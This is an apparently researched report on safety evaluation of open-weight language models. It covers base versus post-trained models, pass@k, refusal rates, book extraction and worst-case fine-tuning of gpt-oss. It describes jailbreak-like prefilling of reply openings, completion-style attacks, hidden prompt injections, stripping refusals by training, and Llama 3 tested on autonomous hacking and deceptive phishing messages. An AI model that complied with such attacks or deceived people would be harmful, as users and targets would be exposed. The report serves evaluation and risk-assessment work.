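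That leaves post-training and the other differences between the two runs. The base models had shorter output limits than their post-trained versions, and the prompt formats varied. No model saw worked examples, which puts base models at a particular disadvantage. A base model asked what B is implicitly saying to A may write A's next line instead of answering. The human markers could also see which model had written each answer.

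DeepSeek's two scores could have very different explanations, and LALA can't distinguish between them. Suppose both versions could answer 45% of the questions, but the base model answered in a usable form 6% of the time and the post-trained model 90% of the time. The formula then gives 2.7% and 40.5%. It gives the same two scores if both models answered in a usable form 90% of the time and post-training raised the underlying ability from 3% to 45%.

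Foster and colleagues suggest that post-training adds linguistic skills piecemeal, but some of the earlier research they cite suggests otherwise. Hu and Levy found in 2023 that models recognised grammatical distinctions more reliably than they answered explicit questions about them, and another study found that base models already had some sensitivity to what speakers imply. Still, explaining an ambiguity in prose takes more than noticing it, so post-training may have added part of the skill. The result does show that someone who types a LALA question into V3 Base, with no further help, will rarely get a useful answer.

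### Base and post-trained models under one prompt

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is fairer when both get the same prompt. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this in October with seven such pairs in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. The models had to decide whether a text fitted a given concept, such as a joke that ends with a surprise. Every prompt began with six worked examples that applied unrelated mechanical rules, which showed the base model the form of the task without revealing anything about the concept.

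The examples got every base model to answer in the right format, with at least 99% of its next-token probability on YES or NO.

The researchers sorted nearly 1,400 concepts by how agreement on them changes as models get stronger. They then measured how closely each model's labels agreed with the consensus of a panel of post-trained models, after correcting for noise.

| How agreement changes with stronger models | Post-trained model's average lead |
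|---|---|
| Reaches a set threshold | 0.036 |
| Still rising | 0.034 |
| Levels off below the threshold | 0.008 (the interval includes zero) |

These leads are small on a scale where 1 is roughly full agreement. In the largest pair, Qwen2.5-32B, the base model was slightly ahead on all three groups. The widest gap was in Llama 3.1 8B, where the instruct version was 0.12 ahead on the concepts where agreement is still rising.

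The comparison is biased in both directions. The researchers left out concepts on which a base model's labels were unusable, for instance because it gave nearly every text the same label. This removed 6% to 51% of the concepts, depending on the model, and makes the base models look better. Using post-trained models to define the right answer favours the post-trained models. Only the Qwen2.5-32B pair passed all three checks the researchers had set for individual pairs, and the researchers call the numbers descriptive.

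A yes-or-no label is also much easier to produce than a paragraph of literary analysis, so the study doesn't show that the LALA gap would disappear under a common prompt. The study does make it likely that an unfamiliar format contributed to the gap.

### Examples in place of post-training

A few examples can make a base model behave much like an assistant. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues put a short set of instructions and three fixed question-and-answer examples before each new question. On their tests, base models prompted this way could match post-trained versions of the time. They also found that the two kinds of model mostly predicted the same next token, and that the differences were concentrated in style, such as how to open an answer or when to add a disclaimer.

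The finding dates from when post-training was lighter than it is now. It is good evidence that much of the helpfulness of 2023 assistants came from pre-training, but it can't be applied to models since trained with long reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

The same approach now works, up to a point, on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test that defeated most of Yu and colleagues' base models. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, made three changes to the set-up:

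- They wrote the job out as a structured log, with thoughts in plain text and tags around each command and its output, which resembles text that base models have seen in pre-training.
- They began the log with the first few steps taken by an instruct model on the same bug.
- If the model tried to submit before editing any file, or kept repeating an action, the software gave it one hint. If it did the same thing again, the run ended.

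With the borrowed steps, all six of Qin and colleagues' base models fixed some bugs. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 fixed 34.2% with one agent program and 39.2% with another. Yu and colleagues got 20.2% from a Qwen 3.5 base model of the same size. Some of the improvement may come from hints in the borrowed steps, which can reveal how the code is organised or which file to look at. Qin and colleagues checked that the steps never contained the fix.

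The choice of agent program also mattered. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 scored 21.9% with SWE-agent and 33.0% with OpenHands, using the same weights on the same bugs. An older Qwen model did worse with OpenHands, dropping from 7.4% to 4.0%. A tester who tries only one program will therefore underrate some models and can't know in advance which ones.

Prompting can't make up for every gap in a model's training. Qin and colleagues also tested checkpoints of their own model throughout pre-training, using the same method. The model fixed 10.2% of the bugs just before its training text first included records resembling an agent's work, and 27.3% at the end of the stage that introduced them. That stage also taught the model to handle longer texts, so the records may not explain the whole gain. Either way, the later checkpoint fixed bugs that the earlier one did not fix with the same prompting.

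### Pass@k

A single attempt is weak evidence about a model that answers differently each time. Testers therefore often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If a tester draws n samples for a problem and c of them are right, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the share of those choices in which every sample is wrong. The tester computes the estimate for each problem and averages over all of them.

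Suppose 2 of a model's 10 samples for a problem are right. For k = 1, the estimated chance of solving the problem is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five samples, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so the estimated chance that at least one of the five is right is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Qin and colleagues ran each model eight times on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. These are the results with SWE-agent:

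| Base model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@8 (%) | Bugs fixed in all eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4 | 24.2 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 41.4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 34.2 | 56.2 | 67 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 59.4 | 82 |

Which column matters depends on the use. A company that wants to leave an agent unattended needs the last column. Pass@8 or pass@1,000 is a better measure for an attacker who can check each attempt automatically, because the attacker can discard failed attempts and needs only one success.

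Pass@k doesn't measure whether the user could recognise the right answer among the k attempts. Guessing can also raise the score. On a four-option question, ten blind guesses include the right letter 94% of the time. AIME, a mathematics competition that testers often use, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. At large k, somebody therefore has to read the working to check that the model didn't just guess.

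### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Pass@k is central to a dispute among researchers about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches models to solve new problems or makes them reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. In this kind of training, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. It greatly improves scores in mathematics and code.

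Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, including Llama 3.1 8B and several sizes of Qwen2.5. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew and often overtook them. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and tested it on 821 others.

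| Qwen2.5-7B | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 by concentrating probability on approaches that have already worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%, and that training changes these rates to 80% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 40%, while average pass@256 drops from nearly 100% to about 61%.

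Yue and colleagues also found that a Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. To account for guessing, they removed the problems that the base model could get right without showing any working, and read its solutions to the hardest ones left. They found valid reasoning for five out of six, which is reassuring, but six problems is a very small sample.

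The paper's summary, that base models consistently come out ahead at large k, is too strong for its own data. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the models trained with each of the six reinforcement learning methods tested all slightly beat the base model at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). On the 821 competition problems, three of the six matched or slightly beat it. A more defensible reading is that the base and trained models can solve roughly the same problems after a short training run, and that a longer run with GRPO narrowed the range of problems the trained model could solve.

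Two replies from 2025 dispute the conclusion. Wen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that ordinary pass@k credits base models for right answers reached by bad reasoning. When they counted a solution only if the reasoning was also right, trained models stayed ahead even at large k. Liu, Diao and colleagues, in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model never solved, however many attempts the starting model had. But the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the experiment doesn't compare a true base model with its trained version.

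The debate continued in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicted Yue and colleagues in its title. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because Yue and colleagues confine their claim to current methods and leave open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base can do. A base model's pass@256 is therefore a good guide to what a modest training run can make reliable, but not a firm upper limit.

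Nobody in this dispute doubts that a model can gain ability from a stronger teacher. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every k. Fine-tuners with access to a stronger model's outputs can train any open-weight model this way.

#### Llama and Qwen under the same training

The same reinforcement learning can have very different effects on two base models. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) compares Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B after identical training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more. Before training, it already tended to check its work and abandon approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either.

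The researchers then added a step before the reinforcement learning, fine-tuning Llama on a few examples of such behaviour, and it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, so Llama can't simply have been learning the solutions. A tester who had used only reinforcement learning would have wrongly concluded that Llama 3.2 3B had little potential at this game.

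Post-training can amplify habits as well as skills. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) traces models' tendency to give in to a user's stated opinion on MMLU questions partly to particular attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. Llama 3.1 8B has this mechanism before any post-training. In the instruct version, the ten strongest of the early heads had more than twice as much effect as in the base model (0.116 against 0.051), while the components that retrieve the answer hardly changed. Testing only the base model would therefore reveal the habit but underestimate its strength after post-training.

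### When a failure counts as evidence

One verified success proves that a model can do something. Failures prove much less, and how much depends on what the tester tried.

Before claiming that its base model can't write a working attack on a certain piece of software, a developer should first check that the test set-up works. If the model can't complete an easy task in the same format, such as fixing a trivial bug with the same tools, its failure on the hard one is no evidence that it can't write the attack. Spangher and colleagues included simple rules with known answers for this purpose.

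A tester should also look at the wrong answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) tests how well base and post-trained models tell human from AI writing. In 56% of the conditions in one experiment, the model gave the same answer to at least 98% of the texts. Accuracy in such conditions will be close to chance on a balanced set, however much the model has learned about the difference.

Then the tester has to vary the prompt, the examples and the agent program, and draw enough samples. If all n independent attempts at a problem fail, the success rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

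1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 3/n when n is large. Eight failures are compatible with a success rate of 31%. After 1,024 failures the limit is about 0.3%, which sounds negligible, but someone who made another thousand attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Testers should also train an open-weight model on the task, because anyone who downloads it can do the same. If the model still fails after serious attempts at all of this, the developer can reasonably say that it lacks the ability, as long as the claim specifies the prompts, tools, number of samples and amount of training used.

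LALA's result for DeepSeek V3 Base meets almost none of these conditions. Whether the base model really had the skill hardly matters to a decision about releasing its weights, because DeepSeek's post-trained version scored 40.5%. The base weights were therefore at most one round of post-training away from the skill.

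## What safety tests of the released weights show

Safety tests measure either capability, meaning what a model can do, or propensity, meaning what it tends to do when asked. What a base model has learned is stored in its weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too. What the model tends to do also depends on post-training, the prompt and any filter. A developer can therefore test "Llama 3" and get a result that applies to something other than the file people download.

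| Test | What the tester records | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorisation | How often the model continues a training text word for word | Base weights |
| Hazardous knowledge by multiple choice | Share of questions right | Base weights, or instruct weights if the tester uses those |
| Toxicity and bias in continuations | Share of continuations that are hostile or favour a stereotype | Base weights, under one set of prompts |
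| Harmful requests without a filter | Refusals and violations | Instruct weights |
| Harmful requests with a filter | Refusals and violations | The system |
| Hacking by the model alone | Stages of an attack completed | Instruct weights and the tools supplied |
| Human studies | What people achieve with and without the model | Instruct weights, the tools and the people |

### Refusals from a base model

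Meta's safety benchmarks for Llama 3 had over 4,000 prompts for each language or capability. They test the model as an assistant that can accept or refuse a request. The violation rates with Llama Guard therefore measure the filtered system, and the rates without it measure the instruct weights, so Meta's results don't cover the base weights.

A base model has no settled character. It continues a document, which may be a chat with a polite assistant, a hacker's forum post or a crime novel. Its refusal rate is an average over the kinds of text it might be continuing:

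P(refusal | prompt) = Σ_c P(c | prompt) × P(refusal | c, prompt)

where c is a kind of document. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt makes an assistant's transcript 60% likely and a forum thread 40% likely, and that assistants refuse 75% of the time and forum posters 5%. The model then refuses 47% of the time. A prompt that makes the forum thread 90% likely brings this down to 12%, with the same weights and the same request.

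Base models can refuse some harmful requests, although researchers used to assume that models learned to refuse only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and the first LLaMA 7B. They formatted each instruction as a user's message to an assistant and counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase like "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused an average of 48% of the harmful instructions and 3% of harmless ones. Their chat versions refused 90% and 3%.

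Two studies from 2026 found the same behavior in newer models. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used harmful questions from BeaverTails, a public collection. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) used 200 direct requests from another collection, GuidedBench. The requests differed, so rates can be compared only within each study.

| Study | Base model | Harmful requests refused (%) |
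|---|---|---|
| *SafeEvo* | Llama 3 8B | 48.0 |
| *SafeEvo* | Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.2 |
| *SafeEvo* | Mistral 7B | 15.6 |
| *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* | Qwen | 97.5 |
| *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* | LLaMA | 47.5 |
| *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* | Ministral | 29.5 |

The prompt can affect refusal rates as much as the choice of model does. In a follow-up test described in the comments under *Base LLMs refuse too*, Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant layout, and all of them when the prompt began by describing an assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. Some of these refusals were what the post calls "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims that it doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out.

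In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made an even smaller change by fixing the first few tokens of the reply from one base model, Olmo-3-7B, and letting it write the rest. After an apologetic opening, the model refused unsafe requests but also harmless ones, including one about stopping a Python program. Two other openings used the same word and differed only in punctuation and spacing. Olmo gave harmful answers to 42.4% of 200 unsafe prompts after one and to 0.2% after the other.

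A base model that rarely refuses harmful prompts may still not comply with them, because it can ramble or repeat the question instead. On a second set of harmful prompts, *SafeEvo* measured how often the same base models did what the prompt requested. Mistral 7B, which had refused far less often than Llama 3 8B on the first set, complied slightly less often on the second (42.1% against 48.4%). The difference in prompts may explain part of this result.

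The source of the habit is less clear. Chatbot transcripts on the web are an obvious source, and commenters on the 2024 post pointed out that the makers of recent base models filter the pre-training text or add synthetic instructions to it. Neither explains why the first LLaMA, whose web text predates ChatGPT, still refused about half the requests, in short, blunt statements. Another commenter's simpler explanation was that assistants in ordinary text often decline harmful instructions, so a model that predicts what an assistant would say will sometimes decline too.

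Tests of a base model can underestimate its dangerous capabilities even if nobody has trained it to refuse. If it declines half the questions in a written test, the score will understate the knowledge being tested.

Refusal rates are hard to interpret even for finished assistants. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) argue in *RefusalBench* that refusal rates rank frontier models incorrectly on biology research. Their benchmark has 47 groups of three prompts that share a framing and differ only in risk, from benign to dual-use. This distinguishes a model that refuses only the risky version from one that refuses anything about biology.

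### Memorised text

Memorisation tests suit base models much better, since they only require the model to continue a text. The tester gives the model the start of a passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the rest exactly. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), the standard version uses 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the answer.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports such a test on the pre-trained weights. Meta varied the length, language and subject of the passages and weighted the averages by how common each kind was in the training data.

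| Pre-trained model | English, 50 tokens (%) | All languages, 50 tokens (%) | All languages, 1,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.26 | 0.24 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 3.56 |
| Llama 3 405B | 1.13 | 1.03 | 3.91 |

Meta calls these rates low and roughly on par with Llama 2, whose 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.47% in English. The rates rise with model size and with passage length, even though a longer passage gives the model more chances to make a mistake. One likely reason is that the model also gets more text to work from.

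A model with a low average memorisation rate can still have memorised some books in full, which matters a great deal to their writers. A rate of 0.5% could mean that a model has memorised one passage in 200 from every book, or every passage from one book in 200.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore measured books one at a time. They tested 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that Meta had used for training, on 14 open-weight models. For each book they moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time and computed the probability that the model would continue the first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50:

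p = Πⱼ p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁), for j from 51 to 100

A passage counted as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 tries. This threshold is demanding because the model has to give each of the 50 tokens a probability of about 87% on average to reach it.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages across Books3, but practically all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. Passages that the model would complete correctly at least half the time cover 43% of *Harry Potter*. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta, the figure is 0.12%. When prompted with the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the model wrote out a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

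To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers ran the same procedure on books published after Llama 3.1's training. Only copyright notices and popular quotations crossed the threshold. The researchers regard their results as a lower bound because the threshold is strict and longer prompts extracted more text.

*Memorization* (2025) compared nine older books across Llama 3 and 3.1. It suggests that the models reproduce popular books better because those books probably appear many times in the training data.

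#### After post-training

Chat models rarely reproduce training text under the standard test because they answer a prompt instead of continuing it, but the text can still be in the weights. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) describes an experiment in which a colleague fine-tuned ChatGPT on other data and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles from it. A memorisation test of instruct weights can therefore find no training text even if fine-tuning could make the model reproduce it.

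Researchers disagree about how much memorised text models reproduce after fine-tuning. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the paper that Cooper criticises, fine-tuned three models, including the open-weight DeepSeek V3.1, to write passages from plot summaries. It reported that a model could then reproduce up to 85–90% of a book excluded from the fine-tuning.

Cooper objects that this figure counts matches of only five words, while the usual standard is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The researchers also sampled 100 answers for each excerpt and pooled every match. A phrase such as "Two cups on the table" may turn up in that much text without any memorisation. The prompts were detailed summaries of the excerpts, so they could also have given away the wording, although the researchers removed five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt.

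Cooper has published rival measures, so isn't neutral, but the objection is sound. The paper includes no comparison with books the models couldn't have seen, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is coincidence. Cooper accepts the paper's longer matches, some of them hundreds of words long, as genuine. Those matches are enough to show that post-training doesn't erase memorised text.

### Hazardous knowledge

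Testers can measure a base model's knowledge of dangerous subjects with multiple-choice questions scored by log-likelihood, which gives the model little chance to refuse. A well-known public question set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

Guessing raises such scores. If a model knows a share k of the answers to four-option questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

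S = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (4S − 1)/3

A score of 70% then corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers.

As the word "proxy" in its name suggests, the test's main weakness is that it measures dangerous knowledge indirectly. A public test can't include the most dangerous questions and their answers, so this one covers related knowledge and assumes that models with more of it also have more of the dangerous knowledge. Choosing the right answer from a list is also much easier than planning an experiment or working out why one has failed. A high score shows that a model has some of the background an attacker would need, but not that it could guide anyone through the work.

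The lettered format made Falcon-7B look worse at school science than it was. The same failure would be more dangerous in a hazard test because it would make a model look safer than it is. Testers should therefore also try the full-answer format before reporting that a model lacks hazardous knowledge.

### Toxic and biased continuations

Toxicity tests give the model the first half of a sentence, often from the web, and let it write the rest. A classifier then scores each continuation for insults, threats and similar content. Meta ran this kind of test on the first Llama models in 2023 and found that the largest was the most toxic.

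A toxicity score depends heavily on how many continuations are sampled per prompt. Some testers draw 25 and report how often at least one is toxic. If a model writes something toxic 5% of the time, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. Both figures describe the same behaviour, so a toxicity score is hard to interpret without the number of samples.

Bias tests often use pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. The tester reports the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version. A score of 50% would mean no overall tendency toward either version, but a model with strong biases in opposite directions could also score 50%. A sentence can also be more probable because it contains a more common word, rather than because of bias.

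These tests all measure how a model continues the kinds of text the tester chose. A base model that predicts web text well will also predict hostile web text well, which a firm building a filter for abusive messages may need. Classifiers also make mistakes, such as treating a quoted insult or a word that a group uses about itself as an attack.

The tests are more useful for comparing base models under identical prompts. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) ran a completion-style attack on three base models. The attack succeeded 9.89% of the time on an ordinary model, and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time on two versions whose pre-training included regular reflections on safety. None of the models had been fine-tuned yet, so the difference must come from pre-training.

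### Llama 3 as a hacker

The remaining tests need a model that can follow instructions. In one part of its cyber testing, Meta connected the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to a Linux computer and had them, without human help, attack another machine with known vulnerabilities as a ransomware gang would. The models were good at finding open ports and network services, but they never got into the machine in 20 runs of the smaller model or 23 of the larger one. By the formula for repeated failures in the previous section, 23 failures are still compatible with a success rate of 12%.

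Meta also tested how well the models could trick someone through personalised messages. One copy of Llama 3 70B played the victim and another judged whether each attempt succeeded. The judge rated 24% of the 70B model's attempts as successful, and 14% of the 405B model's. It would be surprising if the smaller model were really better at deception. A model used as a judge may give higher ratings to messages it wrote itself, and nobody tested the messages on people.

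Other tests measured risks to the user. The 405B model complied with 10.4% of malicious prompts to misuse a code interpreter, compared with 3.8% for the 70B model. Hostile instructions hidden in text succeeded against the 405B model 21.7% of the time. That result matters more than the ransomware test to a firm that connects Llama to its email or files.

#### The study with 62 volunteers

The human study measured uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without it. Meta recruited 62 volunteers from inside the company, 31 experts in offensive security and 31 novices. They attempted one simulated attack with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Meta found that neither group completed significantly more phases of the attack with the model.

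All participants used the model on the second challenge, so the comparison also reflects practice and any difference between the two challenges. Practice would have made the model look more helpful than it was, and a harder second challenge would have made it look less helpful.

The groups were also small. For two independent groups of N people with success rates near S, a difference has to exceed roughly

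1.96 × √(2S(1 − S)/N)

to count as significant. With S = 0.5 and N = 31, that is 25 percentage points. The same people took part in both stages, which should lower the threshold somewhat, but a modest gain for novices could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Planning a chemical or biological attack

In Meta's weapons study, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack, from obtaining the agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal scientific training and others had a moderate amount. The control teams had only the internet. The remaining teams also had a Llama 3 model with web search, code execution and a library of several hundred relevant papers.

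Experts scored the plans for accuracy, detail, the chance of avoiding detection and the likelihood of success. The teams with Llama did not score significantly higher, either overall or in separate analyses of each model (70B and 405B) and each type of scenario (chemical and biological). Meta concluded that releasing the models was unlikely to increase the danger from chemical and biological weapons.

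This study was better designed than the cyber study. It had a control group, a preliminary study to check that the sample was large enough, and tools that an actual attacker might add. But the paper doesn't report how many teams took part, so readers can't judge how large an effect the study could have missed. The study also assessed only written plans. Someone with a good plan may still fail in the laboratory, and a model might help most there, by explaining why a step went wrong.

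#### What the studies leave open

Both studies tested a particular version of Llama 3 with particular tools, over a few hours. If the model refused some of the volunteers' requests, the studies partly measured refusals that an attacker could train away. An attacker could also train the model on hacking exercises or give it better agent software. Neither study tested later models, which can do more.

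By 2026, the cyber result is clearly out of date as a guide to open models in general. Llama 3 never broke into a machine with known vulnerabilities, while GLM-5.2 had some success building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine in a CAISI test. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers of closed models have reported approaching critical risk thresholds. They expect that open models, which are some months behind, could soon cross such thresholds too.

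However, the hacking scores for GLM-5.2 come from the model working alone, so they don't show how much it would help a novice. In biology, CAISI's safeguard tests measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions, not what a person could do with the answers. A developer that wants to make Meta's claim about a 2026 model would need to run a new human study, using current tools and a version of the model with its refusals trained away.

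### From the weights to a product

A publisher of crime novels that builds a writing assistant on Llama 3.1 70B can rely on some of these findings much more than on others.

Evidence that the weights contain something is the most likely to hold for the publisher's fine-tuned model. Casper and colleagues point out that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, so the publisher should assume that hazardous knowledge and memorised text survive fine-tuning. Evidence that the weights lack something is weaker, because the publisher's own training or a search tool can supply it.

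The instruct model's refusals are only a starting point, since fine-tuning can weaken them. The base model's refusals are even less useful to the publisher, which will replace the prompts that produced them. Llama Guard's results apply only if the publisher installs it, and they vary by language. In Meta's tests, the filter cut violations by 86% in English and 48% in Italian.

The publisher needs to measure toxicity again with its own prompts, because some of the text it wants, such as a murderer's dialogue, is meant to be unpleasant. The human studies don't show whether the finished assistant will be safe, because it will have different training and tools.

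The memorisation results matter most to this publisher. The 70B model can write out *Harry Potter* almost word for word, even though Meta reports an average memorisation rate of only 0.60% for it. The publisher should therefore check the assistant's drafts against existing books before printing any of them.

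## Testing what the weights could be turned into

Meta's human studies don't set an upper limit on how dangerous a modified copy of Llama 3 could be. People can remove the safeguards from open weights. They can also train a model to get better at something harmful, which adds new abilities rather than uncovering existing ones.

Let C be a model's score on a test of some dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software. Then

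C(as released) ≤ C(after the tester's best attempt to raise it) ≤ C(after anyone's best attempt)

A developer deciding whether to publish weights needs to know how harmful a misuser could make the model, but testing the model as released measures only what it can do unmodified. In worst-case fine-tuning, the tester trains the model towards harm before release and measures the result to estimate what a misuser could achieve.

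*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was produced jointly by Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. It advises developers to judge open weights by what a well-resourced group could get out of them through fine-tuning. A provider can judge a served system as it will run, with its filters and monitoring. An open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower measured level of ability than a served one.

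### The attacker in OpenAI's study

OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind on gpt-oss, its open-weight release of August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticize developers for estimating the harm from open models by how often the models refused unsafe requests, and cite Llama 3 as an example. The criticism is a little unfair to Meta, which also ran the human studies, but Meta's published tests don't include training Llama 3 for harmful uses.

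The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good tools for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training material on harmful subjects, and a large computing budget. They assumed the attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This assumption makes sense because an organisation that could build its own would gain little from the release.

OpenAI then trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models as an attacker might, using its most effective in-house methods. It wanted to produce a version that no longer refused requests, and to get the highest possible scores in biology and cybersecurity. The version trained not to refuse refused almost nothing and did about as well as the original model on general benchmarks. OpenAI described the training only in outline and did not release the altered weights.

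OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, also covers AI systems that improve themselves. The study left this category out because OpenAI thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in this area and would remain so after a little more training.

#### Two standards

OpenAI judged gpt-oss by two standards. One was marginal risk, meaning what the release would add to what people already had. To measure this, OpenAI tested three rival open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It also tested Perplexity Deep Research, which it believed to be DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

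The other standard was the "High" level in the Preparedness Framework. A model is High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3, a closed model of its own, to be below High. So the argument for release was roughly

gpt-oss after harmful training < o3 < High

OpenAI ran the biology tests on a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what someone could get out of the public version by jailbreaking it. It ran the hacking tests on the public version because that version refused only 0.7% of the time on them.

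### Results in biology and hacking

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own.

| Test | What it asks | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on unwritten know-how | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
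| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why an experiment went wrong | Worse | Clearly better |

In the Gryphon test, the released version of gpt-oss was a poor guide to what its weights could be turned into. It scored zero because it refused every question, but after training it beat OpenAI's approximate 20% figure for human experts. A developer who tested only the released model could have published the zero as evidence of safety.

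On ProtocolQA, the trained model still fell short of the expert baseline of 54%, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically on that kind of problem. TroubleshootingBench tests the same sort of skill with procedures that specialists had used themselves and that aren't available online, so a model can't have memorised them. It has only 52 questions, and its baseline comes from 12 specialists.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more biology tests. The worst-case versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI's summary says the trained gpt-oss underperforms o3, which fits OpenAI's own tests better than SecureBio's. SecureBio didn't compare gpt-oss with Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking because they came out too late.

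OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, without significantly advancing the frontier.

Training improved hacking ability much less. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges (puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string), the score rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks, four easy and one medium, in which a model has to chain many steps together. Every model scored 0% without hints.

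The released gpt-oss never refused the hacking exercises, so the researchers had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent. It misjudged how long a command would take, made mistakes with its tools, or abandoned a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily on general agent work, and more training on hacking did little to fix these weaknesses.

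An attacker can also keep trying. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges at least once. This is only a rough guide, because it comes from extending a curve fitted to the scores OpenAI had. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer, but would probably attract attention long before then when attacking a live system.

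The hacking result is now mostly of historical interest, since GLM-5.2 managed some of CAISI's browser attacks in 2026 without any extra training.

### The rivals had no such training

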